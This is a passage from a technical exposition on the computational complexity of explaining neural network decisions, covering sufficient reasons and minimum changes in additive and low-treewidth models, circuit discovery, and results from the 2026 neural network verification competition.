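| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was slower than both greedy methods on the home-loan data, and on the credit data the better greedy method found reasons almost as short as the new method's.

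Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per curve cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. However, a verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, and a single missed dip can make an insufficient set look sufficient.

### Each call can still be hard

Verification is hard even for a deep subnetwork with one real input (see the section on few inputs), so additivity reduces the number of verifier calls but does not make each call easy in the worst case. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues place the minimum sufficient reason query for these models in Δ2p, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP solver. For general networks, polynomially many calls to such a solver are probably not enough.

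In practice the subnetworks may be small enough that we can list their linear pieces instead. A subnetwork with one input and hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons has at most 65 · 65 · 33 = 139,425 pieces.

The verifier is also unnecessary if each feature has only a few possible values. With 20 features and ten values each, 200 evaluations give every loss exactly. Bassan and colleagues compare this case with real-valued features:

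| Query | General network | Additive, few values per feature | Additive, real values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Σ2p-complete | polynomial | coNP-hard, in Δ2p |
| Minimum change | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Counting, SHAP values of the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
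| SHAP values of the score | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Can a feature ever matter? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last column also applies to integers with many digits, such as amounts of money, because trying every value would take too long.

Counting stays hard in the middle column because a single neuron is a special case of an additive model. If the subnetworks output small integers, the dynamic programme for a single neuron still works, with one term for each value of a feature. The last row is similarly hard, because a feature with weight 1 matters only if the other features can bring the score close enough to 0, and deciding whether they can is a subset-sum problem.

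SHAP values are easier for the score than for the decision. Revealing feature i changes the average score by the same amount whichever features we already know, so its SHAP value is

```
f_i(x_i) − average of f_i
```

If the income subnetwork outputs 2.5 on average, our applicant's SHAP value for income is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. This simple subtraction no longer works once a step function turns the score into a decision, because the same 1.5 points may or may not be enough to cross the threshold.

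Replacing the subnetworks with cubic splines, which are curves made of cubic pieces, removes most of the difficulty with real values. The lowest point of each piece lies at one of its ends or where its slope is 0, so the first three queries take polynomial time.

### Pairs of features are enough to restore the hardness

The loan network from the first section approves if two income reports agree or there is a guarantor. No additive model can compute this rule. Without a guarantor, f1(0) + f2(0) and f1(1) + f2(1) would both have to be above some threshold, and f1(0) + f2(1) and f1(1) + f2(0) both below it. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total.

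*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies *any-order* additive models, in which a subnetwork may take several features as input. The order is the largest number of features that any subnetwork takes. The loan network has order 2 because its score, h1 + h2 + h3 − 1, is the sum of one part that depends on x1 and x2 and another that depends on x3.

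The sorting method fails when features interact, because the loss from freeing several features together may not equal the sum of their separate losses. For the applicant (1,1,1), freeing either x1 or x2 alone loses 1 point, but freeing both also loses only 1 point, since h1 + h2 cannot fall below 0.

Refaeli and colleagues state that finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ2p-hard for some constant order, but their proof has a gap. It starts from formulas in which every term has a bounded number of literals and the last term contains every variable. Such formulas have a bounded number of variables, so the starting problem is easy. The theorem is still true, because another reduction proves it for order 3.

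Take a formula t1 OR … OR tm in which each term is an AND of at most three literals. Its variables are of two kinds, choices y1, …, yn and responses z1, z2 and so on. Deciding whether some setting of the choices makes the formula true for every setting of the responses is Σ2p-complete. We build the following model:

- Each response variable becomes a feature. Each choice y_i becomes two features, p_i for "y_i is true" and q_i for "y_i is false".
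- For each term, a subnetwork outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise.
- For each choice, a subnetwork subtracts a large number if p_i = q_i = 0.
- The constant b is −1/2.

We explain an input on which every p_i and q_i is 1 and some term is true. A sufficient reason with n features must contain exactly one feature from each pair, because otherwise a completion could set both features of some pair to 0. This selection sets the choices. The worst completion sets the other feature of each pair to 0, so the selection is sufficient exactly when the formula, with these choices, is true for every response.

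Pairwise interactions are enough if we add one feature w per term. Let a, b and c be the values of the term's three literals. Then

```
w·c + a·b − 2·a·w − 2·b·w + 3·w
```

contains only products of two values, and its lowest value over w = 0 and w = 1 is a·b·c. A completion can choose w freely, so the worst case is the same as before. The query thus jumps from a small number of verifier calls at order 1 to the full difficulty of general networks at order 2.

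### Small groups of interacting features

Refaeli and colleagues recover efficient algorithms if features interact only within small groups. They link two features whenever some subnetwork reads both, and put features in the same group if a chain of links connects them. In the loan network, the groups are {x1, x2} and {x3}.

Losses add up across groups but not within a group, so we need the loss for every subset of each group, which is 2^s numbers for a group of s features. For the applicant (1,1,1), the score is 1, so the total loss can be at most 1. The most features we can free within that limit are x1 and x2, which leaves {x3} as the minimum reason.

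If the features are Boolean, we can compute all these losses by trying every setting of each group. A dynamic programme then goes through the groups and records the smallest total loss for each number of free features. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in s. For example, thirty features in six groups of five require only 6 · 32 = 192 evaluations of the groups' subnetworks.

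For real-valued features, Refaeli and colleagues use a verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on each loss. They then solve two integer programmes, one using the lower bounds and one using the upper bounds. If both give reasons of the same size, the reason from the upper bounds is a true minimum. Otherwise, the verifier halves the intervals and the process repeats. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description, but each round may need a verifier call for each of the 2^s subsets in every group.

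### Strong sufficiency

If the groups are large, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition of sufficiency. They call a set of features *strongly sufficient* if the decision stays the same even when the free features can take different values in each subnetwork. Two subnetworks that both read x2 may then receive different values of x2, which cannot happen with a real input.

Their example has three Boolean features and two subnetworks, f12 and f23. The input is (1,0,1), and we ask whether fixing x1 and x3 is enough:

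| | f12 | f23 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| each subnetwork picks its worst x2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The decision is 1 for both values of x2, so {x1, x3} is a sufficient reason. It isn't strongly sufficient, because the third row gives a negative score.

Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, since a real completion is the special case in which all the subnetworks use the same completion. The guarantee is therefore sound, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the minimum sufficient reason. The advantage is that the losses of the subnetworks add up again, so the method from the previous section works with one group per subnetwork.

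The integer programmes remain necessary. The clique network from the section on monotone networks has order 2, and lowering a feature never raises the output of any of its subnetworks. The same feature values are therefore worst for every subnetwork, and the two notions of sufficiency coincide. This makes finding a smallest strongly sufficient set NP-hard, even at order 2.

Strong sufficiency doesn't help find the minimum change, because showing that a decision can change requires a real input, and feature values that differ between subnetworks don't form one. When the features fall into small separate groups, the same algorithm does find the minimum change.

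### Sizes and times on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on models of order 2. For strong sufficiency, the models had one subnetwork per feature and one per pair of features, or 105 for the 14 features of the Adult dataset. For the other method, they trained models whose features interacted only within small groups. Free features could change by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for continuous features.

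Each cell gives the new method's result, then the better result of two greedy methods like those above. Sizes are average percentages of all features, and times are average seconds per input.

| Dataset | Strong: size | Strong: time | Small groups: size | Small groups: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7 / 45.2 | 63 / 2,200 | 19.5 / 23.7 | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 / 36.3 | 61 / 1,137 | 23.5 / 29.1 | 243 / 582 |
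| Breast Cancer | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 |
| California Housing | 19.7 / 16.0 | 72 / 18 | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 / 39.9 | 26 / 1,806 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 40 / 168 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 |
| German Credit | 64.9 / 73.9 | 137 / 3,550 | 31.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 29.1 / 27.1 | 131 / 2,766 | 18.9 / 24.5 | 183 / 921 |
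| HELOC | 38.4 / 72.0 | 910 / 3,596 | 21.1 / 55.2 | 710 / 2,991 |

Strong sufficiency gave the shortest reasons on only four of the nine datasets. It was faster on all of them except California Housing, which has just eight features. The method for small groups always gave the shortest reasons on average, but it was slower on California Housing and Diabetes.

Some of the largest gaps reflect time limits. On German Credit, the fixed-order greedy method finished for only 4 of 200 inputs in the first experiment. The gap in size is also smaller against VeriX+, a better competitor that tries to drop whole blocks of features at once. On Adult, VeriX+ found reasons as short as the strongly sufficient ones, at 25.5% of the features, but its median time was 332 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the strongly sufficient reasons.

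On the two datasets with eight features, Refaeli and colleagues could also compute true minimum reasons by trying every set of features. The strongly sufficient sets were somewhat larger than these, averaging 0.82 features instead of 0.62 on Diabetes and 1.57 instead of 1.26 on California Housing.

The reasons also grow when the guarantee covers more inputs. On the Heart Disease dataset, letting continuous features take any value within the training data's range raised the average size of strongly sufficient reasons from 29% to 61% of the features.

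The cost of larger groups appeared on Bike Sharing:

| Order | Largest group | Average time | Inputs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 features | 243 s | all |
| 3 | 5 features | 914 s | all |
| 4 | 6 features | 3,501 s | 32% |

### Chains, trees and treewidth

The features of a model can form one large connected group even if few of them interact directly, for example when feature 1 interacts with feature 2, feature 2 with feature 3, and so on. *Treewidth* measures how far the pattern of interactions is from a tree.

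To define treewidth, we place the features in overlapping sets called bags and join the bags into a tree. Any two features that interact must share a bag, and the bags containing a given feature must form a connected part of the tree. The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest possible width. A chain has treewidth 1, with bags {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on. A ring has treewidth 2. If all d features interact with one another, they must all share a bag, so the treewidth is d − 1.

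With Boolean features, low treewidth lets us find the lowest score exactly. We go through the bags and remember only the values of features that will still interact with later ones. In the three-feature example, after evaluating f12 we store the lowest score so far for each value of x2:

```
x2 = 0:  −2
x2 = 1:   3
```

Adding f23 gives 1 in both cases, so the lowest score is 1. Unlike strong sufficiency, this method makes both subnetworks use the same x2.

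For treewidth w, the tables have at most about 2^(w+1) entries per bag, however large the weights are. Checking a sufficient reason and finding a subset-minimal one are therefore FPT in the treewidth. Minimum change is also FPT in the treewidth if the tables record the number of altered features. If each pixel in a 28 × 28 black-and-white image interacts only with its direct neighbours, the treewidth is 28. The tables then have a few hundred million entries per bag, compared with 2^784 possible images.

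Finding a minimum sufficient reason is harder, and with large weights it is NP-complete even at treewidth 1. The proof lets one feature x0 interact separately with each of the others. Freeing feature i adds a loss of L + p_i if x0 = 0 and L + M − p_i if x0 = 1, where L is so large that fixing x0 never gives a smaller reason. The total loss must stay within one limit for x0 = 0 and another for x0 = 1. With suitable limits, the numbers p_i of the freed features must add up to an exact target, as in the proof for two hidden neurons. If the subnetworks output small integers, an algorithm with larger tables solves the query in polynomial time for each fixed treewidth.

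Counting requires more information than the lowest score. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, study classifiers that output 1 when a polynomial in Boolean features is at least 0. An any-order additive model with Boolean features is such a classifier, because one can write each subnetwork as a polynomial in its input features. They build a decision diagram whose nodes store the sum so far and the values of features that occur in unfinished terms.

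As with a single neuron, large weights can produce exponentially many different sums, so Chubarian and colleagues merge nodes with similar sums. They apply this to Bayesian network classifiers, which compare the probability of the features under two classes. For n features and treewidth k, they obtain a diagram whose size is polynomial in n^k, in 1/ε and in the number of digits in the probabilities, where ε is the permitted error on inputs drawn from the classifier's own distribution. The diagram may therefore classify some inputs differently from the original classifier, and a sufficient reason for the diagram's decision may fail for the original classifier.

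### Why a dense layer lacks this structure

In a dense layer, every neuron takes every feature as input. A single such neuron puts all d features in one group and raises the treewidth to d − 1. For Boolean inputs, the AND neuron from the first section equals the product of all d features, which is an interaction of the highest possible order. With 784 pixels, the tables above would need about 10^236 entries.

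Only weights of exactly 0 remove links between features; a weight of 0.001 links a feature to the others just as a weight of 1 does. A network with one hidden layer in which each neuron takes at most k features as input is an additive model of order k, but a dense second hidden layer combines these neurons' outputs and can make all the features interact.

The wiring can also suggest interactions that don't exist. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z, so two neurons that read every feature can together compute a plain weighted sum. Detecting such cases is hard in general. Let g(z) be a network that computes a formula, and add two Boolean inputs x and y:

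```
max(0, g(z) + x + y − 2)
```

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0 and x and y don't interact. If some z satisfies it, the output for that z is x·y. Deciding whether two features of a given network ever interact is therefore NP-hard.

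## Does it help to look only for small explanations or small circuits?

We can limit the search to explanations with at most k features, without restricting the network. This helps if a proposed explanation is quick to check, so it helps find a small change that alters a decision but not a small sufficient reason, which is harder to check. The same distinction applies to circuits, which are small sets of neurons that reproduce a network's behaviour. A circuit is easier to find if it only has to match the network on one input, because that is quick to check.

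### Few changes are easier to find than short reasons

To find out whether changing at most k Boolean features can alter a decision, we can try every set of at most k features and run the network once for each. Ordyniak and colleagues note that this works for every model that we can evaluate in polynomial time. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels and a million evaluations per second, the search takes the following time:

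| Changed pixels | Sets to try | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | under 1 millisecond |
| up to 2 | 307,720 | 0.3 seconds |
| up to 3 | about 80 million | 80 seconds |
| up to 4 | about 16 billion | 4.4 hours |
| up to 5 | about 2.5 × 10^12 | 28 days |

The number of sets grows roughly like d^k for d features, so this is an XP algorithm with k as the parameter.

There are just as many candidates for a sufficient reason, but for each one the network's decision has to stay the same on every completion. Fixing a single pixel leaves 2^783 completions, or about 5 × 10^235. The query is coNP-hard even for k = 0, where no pixels are fixed and the question is only whether the network makes the same decision on every image. So unless P = NP, no XP algorithm exists with k as the parameter.

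Limiting the number of *free* features would make each check fast, but a reason that fixes nearly every feature explains very little. With two free pixels, there are 306,936 candidates with four completions each, and every candidate fixes the other 782 pixels.

Short reasons are easier to find in monotone networks, where checking a candidate takes only two evaluations, so trying all sets of three pixels takes about 160 million. The clique network from the section on monotone networks shows that an FPT algorithm is unlikely even for these networks. In additive models, sorting finds a minimum reason without any limit on k.

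If the features are real numbers, trying a set of k features means solving a verification query with k inputs. This takes polynomial time when both k and the network's depth are fixed.

### Can we avoid the d^k search?

An FPT algorithm for minimum change would avoid it, but is unlikely to exist even for one hidden layer. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if at least one of these rules applies:

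- steady job and savings;
- savings and guarantor;
- guarantor and existing customer.

We can write this as a network with one AND neuron per rule and an output neuron that returns 1 if any of them is on. For an applicant with all four features, every rule applies. To get a refusal, we must change at least one feature in each rule, for example savings and guarantor.

The *hitting set* problem is to find k elements that include at least one from every set in a list. It is W[2]-complete, so minimum change is W[2]-hard in k for networks with one hidden layer, even if all weights are 1. Ordyniak and colleagues (2025) prove the same for decision sets, which are lists of rules like the lender's. The 2024 version of their paper showed only W[1]-hardness.

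If the rules are short, there is a faster method. We pick a rule that still applies. One of its features has to change, so we try changing each in turn, and after each change we repeat the process with another rule that still applies. With r features per rule, k changes lead to at most r^k combinations, regardless of how many features there are in total. For two features per rule and k = 10, that is at most 1,024 combinations.

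This method can fail even when each hidden neuron reads only a few inputs. Each hidden neuron in the clique network reads just two, yet minimum change is W[1]-hard in k. The method works on the rule network because a single active neuron is enough for approval, so every active neuron must be switched off. The clique network's output neuron instead counts how many hidden neurons are on, so no particular hidden neuron has to be on.

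### Does minimum change get harder with depth?

Barceló and colleagues found that looking only for small explanations or small circuits helps in a limited sense. They measure the difficulty with a hierarchy of problems on circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The problem is to set exactly k of the circuit's inputs to 1 so that the circuit outputs 1. The circuits have a fixed depth, and at level t, every path from an input to the output passes through at most t gates with many inputs. Fellows, Hermelin and colleagues (2008), in *A purely democratic characterization of W[1]*, showed that the first level equals W[1] and that level t contains W[t].

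For every t, Barceló and colleagues prove two statements about minimum change in networks with 3t + 2 hidden layers:

- it is hard for level t of the majority hierarchy;
- it belongs to level 3t + 7.

For the first statement, they turn a majority circuit into a network. Two ReLU neurons can replace a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs have a sum s of at least r:

```
max(0, s − r + 1) − max(0, s − r)
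```

If all inputs are 0, the circuit outputs 0. Changing that output by altering at most k features then means finding at most k inputs such that setting them to 1 makes the circuit output 1.

The result requires small weights. Each weight and bias may have at most O(log N) decimal digits, where N is the total number of inputs and neurons, so no weight can exceed a fixed power of N. At a fixed depth, each ReLU neuron therefore takes only polynomially many different values, and a group of step neurons can replace it.

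Barceló and colleagues use the two statements to compare networks with 5 and 35 hidden layers (6 and 36 layers counting the output layer). For 5 hidden layers (t = 1), minimum change belongs to level 10 of the hierarchy, and for 35 hidden layers (t = 11), it is hard for level 11. If the levels are distinct, as experts believe, the query is strictly harder for the deeper networks.

The query is already W[2]-hard with one hidden layer, so it is not easy with 5. The result also does not separate 5 hidden layers from 10, because the bounds for these depths overlap. The result has little effect on the running time, since trying all sets takes about d^k evaluations at any depth. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the clique network rules out an exponent that grows more slowly than k, even for one hidden layer.

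### Trees, rule lists and ensembles

Ordyniak and colleagues combine the size of the explanation with limits on the model. They study decision trees, decision lists (rules that apply in a fixed order) and ensembles, which combine several models by majority vote. The table gives some of their results, where k is the size of the explanation and "XP" means there is an XP algorithm but probably no FPT algorithm.

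| What is small | Minimum sufficient reason | Minimum change |
|---|---|---|
| One tree: k | XP | polynomial |
| Ensemble: number of trees | NP-hard | XP |
| Ensemble: number of trees and k | XP | XP |
| Ensemble: size of each tree and k | coNP-hard | XP |
| Ensemble: number and size of trees | FPT | FPT |
| One rule list: k | coNP-hard | XP |
| One rule list: length of rules and k | coNP-hard | FPT |
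| Ensemble: number of lists and of rules in each | FPT | FPT |

In this table, the minimum sufficient reason query is FPT only if the whole model consists of few parts; a small k is never enough. Suppose there are T rules in total, each of any length. Each rule can require a feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are at most 3^T kinds of features. Features of the same kind are interchangeable, as in narrow binarised networks.

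Ordyniak and colleagues derive many of their FPT results from a general theorem about Boolean circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and a constant number of majority gates. Its parameter is the *rank-width* of the wiring, a measure that is small whenever treewidth is small. The theorem is of limited use for neural networks because each neuron that counts its inputs needs its own majority gate.

An ensemble of many small trees resembles a wide layer of simple neurons whose outputs are added up. For such ensembles, even finding a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard when every tree has constant size. This suggests that a network with many neurons can be hard to explain even if each neuron is simple.

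The order in which a model's parts read the features also matters. The 2024 version by Ordyniak and colleagues also covers decision diagrams. Both queries in the table are FPT when there are few diagrams, all narrow and all reading the features in the same order. If the orders differ, finding a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard even for a constant number of diagrams of constant width. The counters for narrow binarised networks avoid this problem because every neuron can read its inputs in the same order.

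### Small circuits for one input

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal parts rather than its input features. They often look for a *circuit*, a subset of neurons or larger components that produces some behaviour of the network. To test a circuit, they fix the outputs of all other components, for example at 0 or at their average values.

The loan network from the first section has three hidden neurons. For the applicant (1,1,1), h1 and h3 output 1 and h2 outputs 0. Keeping only h3 gives a final sum of 1 − 1 = 0, which is enough for approval, so {h3} is a sufficient circuit for this applicant, but not for every applicant. Without h1 the network would reject (1,1,0), and without h2 it would reject (0,0,0). A circuit that matches the network on all eight inputs needs all three neurons.

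Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a range of such queries. Besides the smallest sufficient circuit, they consider:

- ablation, which asks for the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output;
- clamping, which asks for neurons that change the output when fixed at a chosen value;
- patching, which replaces some neurons' outputs with those from a different input;
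- necessary circuits, which share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

Many of these queries are NP-hard, and some are Σ2p-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that many remain W[1]-hard when the depth and other features of the network and circuit are bounded, and that several are hard to approximate.

The clique network shows why these bounds don't help. We give it a single input x and add one neuron per vertex:

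```
v_i  = max(0, x)                 for each vertex i
e_ij = max(0, v_i + v_j − 1)     for each edge {i, j}
output = step( sum of all e_ij − k(k − 1)/2 )
```

For x = 1, all hidden neurons output 1. If the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, the network outputs 1. Suppose a circuit with at most k + k(k − 1)/2 neurons still outputs 1. It needs at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, which leaves at most k vertex neurons. An edge neuron outputs 1 only if the circuit contains both of its vertices, so these vertices must form a clique. For k = 3, a circuit of six neurons exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle.

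This network has one input, two hidden layers and weights of 1. The size of the circuit and the bias of the output neuron depend only on k. Finding a small circuit in a network of unlimited width is therefore W[1]-hard, even if we bound the depth, the number of inputs, the weights, the biases and the circuit size all at once.

Ablation is hard for a similar reason. Suppose we add a layer of neurons that output 1 in front of the lender's rule network. Removing one of these neurons has the same effect as changing a feature. Removing an AND neuron instead doesn't help, because removing any neuron that feeds it also switches it off. Finding the fewest neurons to remove is therefore a hitting set problem.

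For one input, we can still try every set of u neurons and run the network once for each. With 1,000 neurons, there are about 166 million sets of three but more than 10^15 sets of six. If the whole network is small, we can try all its subsets, about a million for 20 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues' robustness query asks whether the output stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a given set. We can answer it by trying the subsets of that set, so the query is FPT in the set's size.

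Some simpler queries take polynomial time. For example, we can find all neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on every input in both lists.

### Answers that must hold for every input

Requiring a circuit to match the network on every input creates the same difficulty as sufficient reasons do. A circuit with no hidden neurons gives the same decision on every input, so it matches the network only if the network's decision never changes either. Checking this is coNP-hard, so limiting the circuit's size does not help, even when the limit is zero hidden neurons.

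Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that it is coNP-complete to check whether a single input can be removed from a Boolean circuit without affecting any decision. ReLU networks can simulate circuits, so the check is hard for them too.

If every combination of input values is allowed, the smallest set of inputs that preserves all decisions is unique and contains exactly the inputs that can affect some decision. We can therefore find it by testing each input with one verifier call. Minimum sufficient reasons have no such shortcut, because a single decision can have several unrelated reasons.

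The shortcut fails if some combinations of input values are impossible. Suppose a model approves a loan when x1 = 1, and x2 always equals x1. Either input can be left out of the explanation, but not both. Simas shows that when inputs are constrained like this, finding a set of inputs that explains the decision within a given size limit is Σ2p-complete.

The size an explanation needs to be also depends on which inputs it must cover. Simas studied a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks with four possible values each. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images, 15 blocks were necessary. Checking all possible images was feasible because, in a tree, a set of blocks is insufficient exactly when two leaves with different predictions have compatible conditions on those blocks.

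### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Removing neurons is less predictable than freeing features. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add features, but adding a neuron to a circuit can break it. Suppose three neurons contribute 1, 2 and −2 to a score, and a circuit is acceptable if its score is within 0.5 of the full network's score of 1. Removing any single neuron changes the score to 0, −1 or 3, so each seems necessary. But removing the last two together leaves a score of 1, so the first neuron alone is enough.

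Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish four kinds of minimality:

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Checks for N components |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | about log2 N |
| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | up to about N² |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | N, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
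| minimum | no smaller circuit works | may be exponential |

Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits and find them by binary search. If we remove a network's components one at a time, in any order, some removal must break a working circuit, because the full network works and we assume the empty circuit does not. Binary search finds such a removal with about ten checks for 1,000 components. If each check concerns only one input, this takes polynomial time. But the resulting circuit need not be small, because the search may stop after removing only a few components.

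Hadad and colleagues also give a condition under which adding components never breaks a circuit. The circuit must work for all values that the other components can take over a range of inputs, in any combination, rather than with those components fixed at 0. A component that joins the circuit then takes a value that the check already covered. Circuits therefore behave like sufficient reasons, and a single pass that drops one component at a time finds a subset-minimal circuit.

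### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues check a circuit over a continuous range of inputs by placing a copy of it next to the full network and feeding both the same input. A verifier tests whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They compare this method with one that tests the circuit only on sampled inputs. Both methods drop one component at a time, which is a neuron for the handwritten digits in MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets.

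| Dataset | Sampling: size | Sampling: share robust | Verifier: size | Verifier: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere near the inputs used to find them. The verified circuits were all robust and needed at most about three more components on average. Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits found by fixing the components outside the circuit at 0 or at their averages. Only 33% to 63% of these still worked when those components could vary over a continuous range. The networks tested are standard verification benchmarks, far smaller than current language models, and the method works only on networks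 small enough for the verifier.

Hadad and colleagues use the hitting set problem to find minimum circuits. They look for *blocking sets*, which are groups of components that can spoil the output if the circuit leaves all of them out. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the minimum circuit is the smallest set that does.

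Finding every blocking set could take exponential time, so the experiments searched only for those with up to three components. For a network with 50 components, this takes at most 20,875 verifier calls, which can run in parallel. A solver then finds the smallest set that hits all the blocking sets found so far. No working circuit can be smaller than this set, and if the set passes the verifier's check, it is a minimum circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by dropping one component at a time was the same size as this set, which proved that it was a minimum circuit.

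## Do ordinary trained networks satisfy any of these restrictions?

Few trained networks are small enough to satisfy these restrictions. Small controllers have few inputs, but image classifiers and language models have far too many inputs and neurons for the polynomial-time algorithms described so far. Verification tools still settle many queries about networks with millions of weights, mainly because most of these queries cover only a small range of inputs. Settling one query does not show that the network belongs to a class for which such queries can always be solved efficiently.

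### Three networks and their bounds

The neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it as 45 networks that tell an aircraft when to turn. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's state and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

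The table compares ACAS Xu with a handwritten-digit classifier from the same competition and with Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model from Meta that is small by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | ACAS Xu | Digit classifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 | 4,096 numbers for each of up to 131,072 tokens |
| Hidden layers | 6 | 7 | 32 blocks of several layers |
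| Width | 50 | 250 | 14,336 per token |
| Weights | 13,000 | 575,000 | 8 billion |
| Activation patterns | about 2 × 10^90 | about 10^527 | – |

The bounds on the number of linear regions in ACAS Xu are too large to show that listing the regions is practical, even though the network has only five inputs. The rough bound n^(Hd) gives 50^30, or about 10^51, regions. The more exact formula gives at most about 2.4 million per layer, and therefore about 2 × 10^38 in total. Checking that many regions at a million linear programmes per second would take about 6 × 10^24 years.

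For the digit classifier, the region bound is no better than the number of activation patterns. The classifier's first layer has fewer neurons than inputs, so every combination of active and inactive neurons in that layer can occur.

Llama has no linear regions to list, because its layers multiply values together and use smooth activation functions. The bound based on width and precision still applies, but it is too large to be useful. Between blocks, a single token is represented by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, which allows about 10^19,728 states.

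Nothing in the design of these three networks makes them monotone, convex or additive either. Their weights can have any sign, and their dense layers mix all the features.

A restriction on the query is more useful for language models. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so we can find out whether replacing one particular token in a prompt can change the most likely next token by running the model with every possible replacement. If the replaced token can be anywhere in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 128 million runs. Trying every combination of replacements for two particular tokens takes about 16 billion runs, and for ten it takes about 10^51.

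### How a verifier avoids most of the cases

Verifiers can answer queries about ACAS Xu without listing its regions. They first compute, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's weighted sum over the permitted inputs. A neuron is active for all these inputs if its lower bound is at least 0, and inactive for all of them if its upper bound is at most 0. Either way, it is *stable*, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. Only *unstable* neurons, whose sums may change sign, can require separate cases.

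Take the loan network from the first section, and let x1 and x2 range from 0 to 1 with x3 = 0. Suppose we want to prove that the final sum, h1 + h2 + h3 − 1, never exceeds 0. The third neuron is stable and outputs 0. The first two are unstable, and each outputs at most 1, so these bounds only show that the final sum is at most 1. We therefore split the inputs into two cases:

- If x1 + x2 ≥ 1, then h2 = 0 and h1 ≤ 1, so the final sum is at most 0.
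- If x1 + x2 ≤ 1, then h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ 1, so the final sum is again at most 0.

One split completes the proof, although two unstable neurons could have four activation patterns. This method, called *branch and bound*, splits a case only if its bounds are too loose, but at worst it still needs exponentially many splits. A split can fix a neuron's state, as here, or divide the range of an input. Splitting on neurons works better when there are many inputs, according to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026).

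The standard ACAS Xu test has 186 queries. When researchers first posed them, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 within the 116-second limit per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 92, so about half of the queries needed more than a single pass of bounds.

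### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%), and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. The track had 24 sets of queries, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 sets:

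| Task | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
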